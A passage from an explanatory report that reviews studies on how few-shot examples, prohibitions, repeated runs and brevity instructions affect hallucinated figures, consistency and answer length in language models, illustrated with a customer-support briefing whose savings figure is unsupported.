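| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Small | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

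Three examples lowered the score of ten of the eleven general models and left the other unchanged. Most of the errors were relationships reported for unrelated pairs. Llama 3.1 8B correctly rejected 82% of these pairs without examples but only 20% with three. A model given the filled set might similarly report savings for every pilot.

The choice of examples may have caused this. Khalid and colleagues took them from papers they had labeled as showing a significant, a non-significant or a spurious relationship. Those three categories covered only 13% of the collection, so most papers in the test resembled none of the examples. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't control for the quality of the examples. The labels used as correct answers were also uncertain, because two people who labeled the same 200 papers agreed on only 75% of them.

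Examples didn't reliably teach the layout either. The models had to answer in a fixed format that a program could read. The share of unreadable answers from Qwen2.5-72B rose from 1.1% without examples to 10.8% with three, and was still 5.5% with six. Some models wrote an explanation instead of the required format, and some repeated part of the prompt, which could make the program extract the wrong answer. Unreadable answers aren't hallucinations, but the increase is odd because people often use examples to control format.

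Dwivedi and Soni asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four categories and found that adding examples could raise or lower a model's score sharply. With one example, the score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.53 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with eight it fell back to 0.55. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.91 without examples, 0.64 with two and 0.79 with five. Two of the models did best with no examples, two did best with two, and GPT-4o-mini did best with eight.

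Part of the original drop for Llama 3.3 70B came from a program that misread its answers, an error the researchers corrected. Some of the remaining drop may come from missing categories. With one, two or three examples, at least one of the four categories has no example, so the model might use it too seldom. Dwivedi and Soni don't test this explanation, and it can't account for the model's weaker scores with five or eight examples if those covered every category. If the explanation is right, the problem is very similar to that of the filled set, which has no example of "not reported".

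More examples don't always help either. Tang and colleagues gave seven models up to 160 examples for sorting software requirements into two types. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with about 5 to 20 examples and slowly got worse with more. DeepSeek-V3 leveled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, got worse from the start. Nearly all the models did best with examples that shared distinctive words with the new input. For the briefing, that would be a reason to use examples from other support pilots, though the numbers in those examples would also be the most plausible ones to copy.

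All these tasks involve choosing a category, which is quite different from writing a briefing. An older comparison, *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), suggests that the difference matters. Examples substantially improved the text that models generated, and more examples improved it further. On clinical reasoning, one or three examples worked best, and on tasks that tested understanding of a text, examples made the models worse. The losses in the classification studies may therefore be weak evidence of how well examples work for written documents, but they show that adding a few examples is not always safe.

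### Examples with mismatched numbers

Examples can also show the model what a wrong figure looks like. Aarnes and Setty (2025) tried this in *NumPert* with models that labeled claims true or false by checking them against evidence. They took real claims from fact-checking sites and altered the numbers. For example, changing a company's revenue from $5 million to $50 million made a true claim false.

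Aarnes and Setty tested each model without examples and with two ordinary ones, a true claim and a false claim. They also tested Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash with counterexamples, which were short claims whose numbers didn't match the evidence. The prompt included one counterexample for each kind of alteration, and the correct label was always "false". The table gives the share of correct answers from Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched off. The claims it covers were all true before Aarnes and Setty changed them.

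| Change to the claim | Correct label | No examples | Two ordinary examples | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number raised by 10% and spelled out | False | 59% | 50% | 74% |
| Number spelled out, same value | True | 86% | 82% | 73% |
| Number replaced by a random one | False | 85% | 66% | 91% |
| Number replaced by a range that contains it | True | 62% | 67% | 44% |
| Digits replaced by # signs | False | 16% | 21% | 68% |

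The two ordinary examples made the model worse at catching altered numbers. The counterexamples more than reversed this, but they also led it to reject more claims that were still true. For spelled-out numbers, the model caught 15 percentage points more of the false claims but wrongly rejected 13 points more of the true ones, so it was not much better at telling right numbers from wrong ones.

Hidden digits are an exception. In this test, every claim with # signs in place of its number was false, so a model could learn a simple rule from one counterexample. No such rule exists for the $180,000 in the briefing.

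Aarnes and Setty also read the reasoning that some models wrote before they answered. In one case, a claim gave $330,000 where the evidence gave $300,000. Without examples, the model dismissed this as a minor discrepancy, but with counterexamples it treated the gap as a reason to reject the claim. A manager would want this strictness from a model that checks a briefing, but it could also cause the model to reject "about 200 tickets a week" when the note's figures give 207.

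Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, repeated the test on the smaller Qwen3-8B with similar results. With counterexamples, its accuracy on altered numbers rose from about 63% to 79%, while its accuracy on true claims with restated numbers fell from 85% to 72%. (The comparison is approximate, because the two prompts needed different rules for reading the answers.)

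The need for different rules illustrates how examples can teach a model the format of an answer. Two ordinary examples cut the share of unreadable answers on altered claims from 17.9% to 2.4%. With the counterexamples, the program rejected 58% of answers across the whole test. Nearly all the rejected answers contained a valid label, but the model had added a paragraph of reasoning, probably in imitation of the counterexamples, which included a line of reasoning. Once the program looked for the label anywhere in the answer, only 1.9% remained unreadable.

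Changing the model's parameters by training it on altered claims avoided most of the trade-off. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on all the kinds of alteration got 98% of the altered claims right and 91% of the restated true ones. A few counterexamples in a prompt can change how readily a model rejects claims, but in these tests the model improved at both tasks only after training on thousands of cases.

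Even the trained model had learned something narrower than comparing numbers. In a further test that kept the claims the same but changed the numbers in the evidence, it got 78% right, while the untrained model got 91%. The trained model accepted evidence of "$24.9 million", for instance, as support for a claim of more than $25 million. A model that has seen only one kind of mismatch may not recognize another, and this probably applies to examples in a prompt too.

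These studies test a model that checks figures, so they apply most directly to the second model that a tester might ask to judge a briefing. The model that writes the briefing isn't given a claim to accept or reject. The closest equivalent in its prompt would be an example of a bad savings line with a correction. That would show the model the mistake, but it would also put another unsupported amount into the prompt.

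### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and examples seem to affect them differently. *NumPert* allows a fairly clean comparison because Aarnes and Setty ran three models with this reasoning switched on and off. The table shows how often each model detected a number that had been replaced at random.

| Model | Reasoning off, no examples | Reasoning off, two examples | Reasoning on, no examples | Reasoning on, two examples |
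|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 89% | 75% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 66% | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 94% | 90% | 92% |

The two ordinary examples lowered all three scores with reasoning off and raised them slightly with reasoning on. Scores for GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3, which Aarnes and Setty tested only with reasoning, changed by about one point. A plausible explanation is that models depend less on surface features of the examples when they work through the evidence first. But on percentages with a minus sign added, two examples still lowered the accuracy of the reasoning version of DeepSeek-R1-32B from 32% to 22%.

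The pathogen-disease study's results point the same way, but less clearly than its summary suggests. Khalid and colleagues write that reasoning models consistently benefited from examples, but six examples improved four of the five models and made one worse. QwQ-32B rose from 0.71 to 0.81, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0.77 to 0.80. Two small models trained to imitate R1 also gained, but a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained the same way fell from 0.75 to 0.65. With three examples, only QwQ-32B clearly improved.

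Two examples barely changed GPT-5's results when it checked claims, yet the phrase list in the surgical-coding study improved its results a great deal. The likely reason is that the claims came with all the evidence GPT-5 needed, whereas the surgical reports didn't show which codes the hospital used. The customer-support note is also missing information, but an example from another pilot can't supply it. For the savings line, an example can at most show a reasoning model that "not reported" is an acceptable answer.

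## Whether the same prompt gives the same figures each time

If the manager runs the customer-support prompt twice, the two briefings may match in layout and claims but differ in values. For example, both might have the same headings and a savings line, but one might put the savings at $180,000 and the other at $95,000. Worked examples mostly affect the layout, and a negative prompt, if it works, affects which claims appear. Neither is meant to control the values, though an example can change them by supplying a number to copy.

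Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, used a schema to fix the layout and measured separately how much the choice of claims and the values varied. They asked eight models the same three questions about 100 customer-support records, such as the top three pain points, and requested ten answers to each. To compare the choice of themes in two answers, they calculated

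change in themes = 1 − 2*M*/(*K*₁ + *K*₂)

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of themes in the two answers and *M* is the number they share. Two top-five lists with two themes in common score 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. For each shared theme, they divided the difference between the two counts by the larger count, so 40 complaints in one answer and 50 in the other gives 0.2. The table covers the five models that returned at least nine valid answers to every question.

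| Model | Change in themes | Difference in counts for shared themes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.88 | 0.13 |

So the choice of claims varied far more than the values. Some of this variation may only be rewording, because a program matched themes by how similar their names were. In a second set of runs with Claude Fable 5, the change in themes was 0.55 under the standard matching rule, 0.36 under a looser one and 0.81 under a stricter one. The counts were also based on the records, so differences between them reflect sorting or counting, not invention. A savings figure with no such basis could vary much more.

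A prompt that asks for consistency can still give different figures each time. Bagal and colleagues wrote a prompt that told Claude Opus 4.8 to use standard labels, keep categories separate and break ties by a fixed rule. It did better than their other two prompts, but on 1,000 records the change in themes was still 0.77 and the counts for shared themes differed by 24%. With a system that looked up stored categories, the change in themes was 0.10 and the counts for shared themes never changed.

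Consistency also depends on the type of question. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) describes eight runs of one 44-question prompt about the same paper. The answers had an average similarity of 0.92 for factual questions, such as the publication reference, and 0.55 for questions that asked for a justification. These scores compare whole texts, so two answers that differ only in a number can still score high.

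### The chance that two runs agree

Suppose a model gives the first possible value with probability *p*₁, the second with probability *p*₂, and so on. Two independent runs both give the first value with probability *p*₁², so the chance that they agree on some value is

P(agree) = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *pₙ*²

If the model has no basis for a savings figure and spreads its guesses evenly over five amounts, two runs agree 5 × 0.2² = 20% of the time. Suppose the prompt then includes an example with savings of $45,000, and the model copies this amount in 70% of its answers and gives each of three others in 10%. Agreement rises to 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52%. The briefings are no more truthful, because the note has no cost data and all four amounts are invented.

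For three runs, the formula uses cubes instead of squares, and adding the example to the prompt raises agreement from 4% to about 35%. A regeneration test that counts a figure as stable if it appears in all three runs would therefore pass an invented amount almost nine times as often.

Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose three invented amounts have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1. Two runs then give the same amount 34% of the time. At 0.2, the probabilities become about 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16, and agreement rises to 51%, although the model still has no information about the savings.

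The formula assumes independent runs, so each run needs a new chat. In the same chat, the model's input includes its earlier figure, which it can repeat.

### Why runs differ at temperature zero

The same prompt can produce different texts even at a temperature of zero, where chance should play no part. This happens partly because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer may evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A language model's probabilities depend on a very large number of additions.

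*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, attributes most of the variation between answers to the same prompt to the way servers batch requests from many users. The size of a batch affects how the software splits up the sums, so the number of other people using the server can change the probabilities slightly. That is enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The paper gives less weight to the common explanation that the chips work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order.

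Thinking Machines measured the effect by asking a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. By the agreement formula, two runs produced identical text less than 8% of the time. But all 1,000 texts gave Feynman's birth date as May 11, 1918. They first diverged at the next phrase, where 992 put his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so a difference between runs doesn't necessarily mean one is wrong.

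With software that always adds in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Identical output is useful for anyone who needs to reproduce a result, but it would make the regeneration test useless at temperature zero, because an invented figure, such as savings of $180,000, would be the same every time.

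*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips matter too, and that reasoning models are especially sensitive. A small early difference can change their line of reasoning. According to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Google calls its models' output mostly deterministic, OpenAI recommends a setting that reduces the variation, and Anthropic suggests running a prompt several times and comparing the answers.

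### Whether examples make answers more consistent

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions at temperature zero, both without examples and with three or five examples. Adding examples raised the share of questions that got the same answer in all ten runs for 25 of the 40 combinations of model and question set, lowered it for 13 and left it unchanged for two. Median accuracy rose in eight of the 13 combinations where that share fell.

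The published results also show how often a model repeated the same wrong answer. The questions it answered correctly all ten times are included in those it answered the same way all ten times, so subtracting the first count from the second gives the number of repeated errors.

| Model and questions | Examples | Same answer in all ten runs | Right in all ten | Same wrong answer in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
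| GPT-3.5, geometric shapes | None | 92% | 14% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5, geometric shapes | Three | 63% | 47% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5, college mathematics | None | 46% | 15% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, college mathematics | Five | 89% | 34% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B, navigation | None | 65% | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B, navigation | Three | 96% | 78% | 18% |

On geometric shapes, the examples made GPT-3.5 less consistent but much more accurate. On college mathematics, they almost doubled its consistency, but the model then gave the same wrong answer every time on more than half of all questions. Someone who judged the examples by consistency alone would have rejected them for shapes and overrated them for mathematics.

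These models are old, and a choice among a few options leaves less room for variation than a savings figure does. The program that extracted the answers also used many hand-written rules, which may have affected some results. A model can also give the same answer in different words. In the same data, GPT-4o, when given examples, picked the same option in all ten runs for 95% of questions about humorous edits of band and film names, but never wrote identical text all ten times.

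### Changing the wording or the order of examples

Rewording a prompt or rearranging its examples makes it a different prompt, even if the request means the same. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that the order and format of examples can greatly affect accuracy. In 2024 Chatterjee and colleagues introduced POSIX, which Bagal and colleagues describe as an index that measures how changes to a prompt alter the likelihood of the model's responses.

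Researchers have since tried to make models less sensitive. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) lists several approaches, including training on both the original and reworded versions of a request. Another, Mixture of Formats, changes only the prompt, giving each example a different format. This might stop a model from relying too much on one format, but it would be awkward for a briefing, where the examples are partly there to show the layout.

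The manager can check for this sensitivity by swapping the order of the two examples in the mixed set, one with a savings amount and one with "not reported". If the savings line in the new briefing changes from "not reported" to an amount, it depends on the order of the examples as well as on the note.

### Why a repeated figure can still be wrong

In theory, a model repeats figures it has learned but varies its guesses, so a figure that stays the same when the prompt is rerun can be trusted. The regeneration test relies on this theory, but a model may also repeat a guess.

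Suppose that half the figures in a set of answers are recalled and half are invented, and that a recalled figure reappears in 95% of reruns. If invented figures reappear in 20%, then 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%, of the repeated figures are recalled. If an example in the prompt raises the repeat rate for invented figures to 52%, that share drops to 65%, so repetition is still evidence that a figure was recalled, but much weaker evidence.

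To find facts that small open models knew, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, asked each model general-knowledge questions six times each and kept those it answered correctly every time. When they changed the prompt, the models got about 4% to 14% of these questions wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate answers.

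Simhi and colleagues found that between 9% and 43% of such errors came with high certainty. One of their three measures of certainty involves sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning, much like a regeneration test. By that measure, an instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B made 23% of its errors with high certainty on one question set and 31% on the other.

These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers. With everyday prompts, the models gave wrong answers to about 4% to 11% of the questions for which they had the right answer available, so confident errors affected at most about 5% of those questions. That rate is low for a trivia quiz, but it shows that certainty doesn't guarantee a correct answer even when the model has one available, which it doesn't for the customer-support savings.

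One of the everyday prompts included the instruction "Do not speculate or include information you're unsure about." The published rates combine it with other prompts, and all of these had one worked example instead of the original three, so the study doesn't show the effect of that instruction. The study found that two prompt-based remedies, one of which was asking the model to reflect on its answer, worked worst against confident errors.

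Rewording the prompt exposes some errors. When Simhi and colleagues compared the errors a model made under two types of prompt, only 29% to 47% of the errors occurred under both. But errors the model made with high certainty recurred under both prompts more often than other errors, so rewording is less likely to expose them.

Using other models as well seems to help a little. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) describes a detector that compares an answer with several models' answers to reworded prompts. When only one model supplied the comparison answers, balanced accuracy at classifying whole answers fell from 74.0% to 72.1%, and accuracy on single sentences stayed at 69.8%. This is a smaller benefit than Tan and colleagues' work on repeated errors might suggest, although the two studies used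 very different detectors.

### Whether a model abstains every time

Given the same prompt, a model may write "not reported" in one briefing and "$180,000" in the next. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, observed Llama 3.1 8B switching between abstaining and answering on trivia questions. They generated one response to each question at a low temperature and several more at a high one. They then took the questions where the model abstained in the first response, and separated those where it abstained every time from those where it answered at least once. The high temperature makes such changes more likely. Their comparison doesn't show whether a negative prompt makes abstention more consistent, which the manager would need to know.

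The agreement formula at least shows what to expect. Suppose the model spreads its guesses evenly over five amounts whenever it doesn't abstain.

| Briefings with "not reported" | Chance that two savings lines agree |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 30% |
| 90% | 0.9² + 5 × 0.02² = 81% |

A prohibition that halves the number of invented figures would raise agreement only from 20% to 30%. It would also make the briefings less consistent about whether to give a figure at all, since before they always did. A real improvement can therefore still leave the consistency score low. The score can also be high because most briefings make the same mistake. If the note did contain a savings figure, the 81% in the last row would mostly come from briefings that wrongly left it out.

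One good result is also weak evidence that a prompt works. If the model still invents a savings figure in one run in five, a single trial will look fine 80% of the time, and five trials will all look fine 33% of the time.

### What "better" meant in the Epistemic Stability study

In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) tested five procedures for making the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5-chat more repeatable and better grounded in industrial work. None of the procedures is simply a negative prompt or a few-shot prompt. The researchers ran each one 100 times on one fixed task, at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5-chat then rated each result as better than, the same as or worse than an answer produced without the procedure.

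| Procedure | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the prompt until two answers in a row are similar | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Extract the facts first, then write the answer | 34% | 25% | 41% |
| Split the work among four specialized agents | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Add descriptions to the equipment data | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Add a glossary of technical abbreviations | 77% | 22% | 1% |

"Better" was the judge's overall opinion of accuracy, clarity and directness. The judge had no answer key, so these percentages don't measure factual accuracy, and they also don't measure agreement between runs. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge most of this and warn that a model may favor its own style and longer answers.

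The first row also suggests a problem with the judging. The procedure returns the last answer in the series, and the judge compared it with the first, although both answer the same prompt. If the series stops after two answers, there is no reason for either to be better, so the judge should prefer each equally often. A longer series might end on a more typical answer, but that seems unlikely to produce a score of 75 to 7. The published judging prompt labels the two answers "Control" and "Method", which may have biased the judge toward "Method". If so, the scores of 77% and 80% for two other procedures may be inflated as well.

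A simpler explanation for the 100% score is that the expanded data gave the model most of the diagnosis it had to make. The original data listed an expansion valve as jammed. The expanded data added that it was stuck closed and that this causes the compressor to overheat. A person who reviewed 20 of these results broadly agreed with the judge but was less tolerant of wordiness. The gain is good evidence for giving a model better source material.

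The lowest-scoring procedure, at 34%, told the model not to hallucinate information that the facts or the request didn't support. But it also split the task into two steps, and the answers often left out requirements such as monitoring and documentation, so the score doesn't show whether the prohibition helped. A revised version that used the original request as a checklist scored 80%, but in only ten runs.

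## How the two methods change the length of answers

Negative prompts and few-shot examples both affect the length of answers. A prohibition can shorten an answer by leading the model to leave out claims, or lengthen it by leading the model to add disclaimers. An example shows the model how long an answer should be. Because a shorter briefing has less room for invented figures, a manager might also ask for brevity as a third simple remedy.

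### Length and verbosity

*Verbosity* here means words beyond what the task needs. It differs from length, which is the total number of words, and from claim density. These three hypothetical versions of the customer-support briefing show the difference:

- **Padded:** "Customer support matters to every growing business, and response time matters most. The support pilot ran for 6 weeks and handled 1,240 tickets. Over those weeks, median response time fell by 20%, from 50 minutes to 40. The pilot also saved an estimated $180,000. This fits with studies that show 35% savings. Overall, the pilot cut response time by 20% and saved $180,000, which is a strong result."
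- **Terse:** "Support pilot: response time down 20%, $180,000 saved."
- **Well judged:** "The support pilot ran for 6 weeks and handled 1,240 tickets. Median response time fell by 20%, from 50 minutes to 40. Savings: not reported."

| Version | Words | Figures | Figures per thousand words | Invented figures | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 68 | 9 | 132 | 3 | 33% |
| Terse | 8 | 2 | 250 | 1 | 50% |
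| Well judged | 25 | 5 | 200 | 0 | 0% |

The terse version has two fewer invented figures than the padded one, but it also omits five of the six sound figures, so its hallucination rate is higher. These counts include repeats.

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call an answer verbose if fewer tokens could express the same meaning. By that definition, the padded briefing's closing summary is verbose, but the sentence about 35% savings isn't, because deleting it would remove a claim. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, instead count the characters beyond the shortest sufficient answer, which would include the savings sentence. Their score can't go below zero, so the terse briefing would get a perfect score.

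Padding often contains numbers. When Borisov and colleagues asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added other facts, including its diameter of 142,984 kilometers. These additions were correct, but the question didn't call for a number. Of 76 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo padded its answers the least, typically by 23 characters, compared with 87 for the much newer GPT-5.2.

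Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, labeled the parts of 500 answers from ten older models. On average, the core answer made up about 42% of the text, additional helpful information 21%, irrelevant text 18%, explanations 11.5% and conversational phrases 5%. Some explanations are worth keeping because they let the reader check a figure. For example, "from 50 minutes to 40" shows where a claimed 20% reduction comes from.

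### Whether shorter answers contain fewer errors

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) makes the usual argument for shorter text, in this case image captions written by models: "each additional claim is another opportunity for an unsupported assertion." This is a good reason to expect fewer errors in a shorter text, but the share of claims that are wrong could still rise or fall.

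Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the share of supported facts at different answer lengths in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths, broke each text into single facts, and checked every fact against Wikipedia and, if necessary, a Google search. About 94.5% of the facts had support at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, the share fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

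If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography has about 8.6 times as many unsupported facts as a 100-word one. Most of that increase comes from the fivefold length, since the higher error rate multiplies the count by only 1.7.

Zhao and colleagues also tested three explanations for the higher rate:

- **Early errors lead to later ones.** They put a false fact into the first sentence and let the model continue. Later sentences were 91.2% accurate, against 90.8% after the original opening.
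- **A long text makes the model less accurate.** They varied the length of one section and checked the next, which stayed at about 200 words. Its accuracy barely changed.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. Covering two parts raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points.

The third explanation fits the results best, and it would apply strongly to the customer-support note. The note contains only four numbers, which fit into two sentences, so a model that has to write 500 words about it must fill the rest with other material.

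The measured decline may be somewhat too large, because longer biographies probably contain more obscure details, which a single search is more likely to miss even if they are true. The study also covers only one model, from 2024, and facts of all kinds that the model wrote from memory.

A model can shorten its answers and raise the share of claims that are correct if it drops mostly incorrect claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a training method that reduced the average number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. The correct share rose from 29% to 63%. A word limit also shortens answers, but it gives the model no guidance on which claims to drop.

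Brevity can also help when a question has a definite answer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that requiring brief answers raised large models' accuracy by about 26 percentage points on a selected set of benchmark problems. For the missing savings figure, however, there is no right answer for a model to give, even in a shorter response.

### Wordiness as a sign of uncertainty

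Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024 or earlier on questions whose correct answers had at most three words. They told the models to answer as concisely as possible and counted any answer longer than three tokens as verbose. On average, 74% of Mistral 7B's answers were verbose, compared with 14% of Llama 3 70B's.

Verbose answers were less accurate than concise ones. On questions about scientific papers, they contained about 28 percentage points less of the correct answer. The models' internal probabilities also showed more uncertainty in verbose answers on all five sets of questions.

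A hard question can make an answer both wordy and wrong, so cutting words would not necessarily have made the answers correct. When asked for the size of a dataset, which was 3,029, the model replied, "It is very large." That reply is useless but contains no invented figure, and a stricter demand for a short, direct answer might have produced one.

A wordy answer can be a sign that the model is uncertain. But a reader who relied on length would miss many invented figures, because an invented line such as "Savings: $180,000" can be as short as a correct one.

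### Brevity and false premises

Sometimes the correct answer has to reject part of the question. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this, working for Giskard, a company that evaluates AI systems. They based questions in English, French and Spanish on satirical articles and other misleading material. One question is which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. In the published example, a model answers that Italy will send Carabinieri under a confidential agreement.

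Each of 17 models received 876 prompts, 446 with an instruction to be concise, such as "in a few words", and 430 with a neutral instruction or none. Eleven models did significantly worse with the concise instructions, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score for resisting misinformation fell from 84% to 64%, and GPT-4o's from 74% to 63%. The other six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant difference.

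Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, explains the result by arguing that a rebuttal takes space, so a model that has to be brief must either make something up or seem unhelpful. But "No such plan exists" is only four words, and the scoring rules accepted a plain statement that the model didn't know of the event. The instruction may therefore have discouraged the models from giving a good answer even though they had room for one.

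All 17 models are old, and none is a reasoning model. The three models that judged the answers were among those tested. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) covers newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but doesn't repeat the comparison of concise and neutral instructions. It reports that reasoning models were no better than others at resisting false premises.

In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on newer models. They wrote 300 requests with a false premise, such as "Explain why GPT-4's parameter count reached 10 trillion", and added one kind of instruction at a time. The table averages their results for six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

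| Added to the request | Accepted the premise without a hedge | Accepted it with a hedge | Share of acceptances with a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 3.3% | 64% |
| A request to be brief | 4.0% | 2.4% | 38% |
| A length limit | 10.8% | 1.3% | 11% |
| A rule against extras, such as "skip the intro" | 11.9% | 0.5% | 4% |

The models accepted more false premises under a length limit and stopped expressing doubt about most of those they accepted. A plain request to be brief did much less harm. The models differed widely under the length limit. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 25% of the premises without expressing doubt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted none.

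Chen and colleagues then varied the limit from 50 to 3,000 words in four of the models, always with a rule against extras. On average, the models accepted 27% of the premises without a hedge at 50 words, 28% at 3,000 and 17% with no limit. A 3,000-word limit leaves plenty of room for a correction, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation. A stated limit may lead the model to treat the request as an order for a finished text and produce it. GPT-5.1 fits Dora's explanation better, since its rate fell from 18% at 50 words to 12% at 3,000, about the same as its rate with no limit.

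Banning disclaimers did far more damage than limiting length. When the prompt told the models to state the premise as fact, without caveats or hedging, they accepted 55% to 97% of the premises, compared with 10% to 26% when the prompt set only a 50-word limit. A manager who is tired of disclaimers might add such a ban without realizing that it also discourages models from answering "not reported".

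The false claim is already in the prompt, as in the tests with made-up medical terms, so these results apply most directly to a request such as "Explain in 50 words how the pilot saved $180,000."

### What prohibitions do to length

A prohibition can make a briefing longer or shorter, depending on what the model writes in place of an invented figure. Deleting "The pilot also saved an estimated $180,000" from the padded version shortens it by seven words, and replacing that sentence with "Savings: not reported" shortens it by four. But the model might instead write a 17-word sentence such as "The note contains no cost data, so any estimate of savings would be speculative at this stage." Four such sentences, one for each of four missing items, would be as long as the whole padded briefing.

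Flagging also adds words, but usually only one or two per figure. "Saved $180,000 (unverified)" is short because it keeps the guess.

In Lucic's test with source material, documents written under the prohibition were about 20% longer than those written under flagging, but this doesn't show whether either was longer or shorter than an ordinary answer.

Lucic also tried removing key sections from the source material. Only 0.4% of the figures were then unsourced, and the model wrote qualitative analysis where it lacked numbers. This is much better than inventing statistics, but it can turn into padding. The customer-support note contains few extra numbers, so a model that keeps to its usual length under a prohibition would have to fill most of the briefing with general remarks about customer service.

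### What examples do to length

Few-shot examples can lead a model to write answers of similar length. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models wrote substantially shorter stories when the prompt contained five examples with short answers. Models without that training often went on after the answer to write more questions and answers. Most people use instruction-trained models, so short examples should usually shorten the answers they get.

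*GRAD* (2025) describes a system that writes examples to suit each new question. Its short, focused examples led to more concise answers than examples retrieved from a collection did, and fewer answers reached the 256-token cutoff. The two kinds of example differed in content as well as length, so the length of the examples may not explain the whole effect.

Short examples don't seem to reduce accuracy. *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) compared a few long examples with a larger number of short ones that took up the same amount of prompt space. The short ones usually worked better for question answering, but the best length depended on the task and the model.

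Learning from short answers doesn't always make a model's own answers shorter. Poddar and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-3-mini, on answers mostly written by people, and its answers became about 25% longer relative to the reference answers. They suggest that the training may have disrupted the model's ability to stop at the right point. The study tested training rather than prompting, but its result is a reason to measure how examples affect length instead of assuming it.

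The example briefing's length should suit the amount of data in the new note. If the returns pilot in the mixed set has a 25-word briefing, that encourages the model to write a customer-support briefing of similar length, which is about right. A 300-word example would probably encourage it to write far more than the note can support.

### Word limits, "no preamble" rules and short examples

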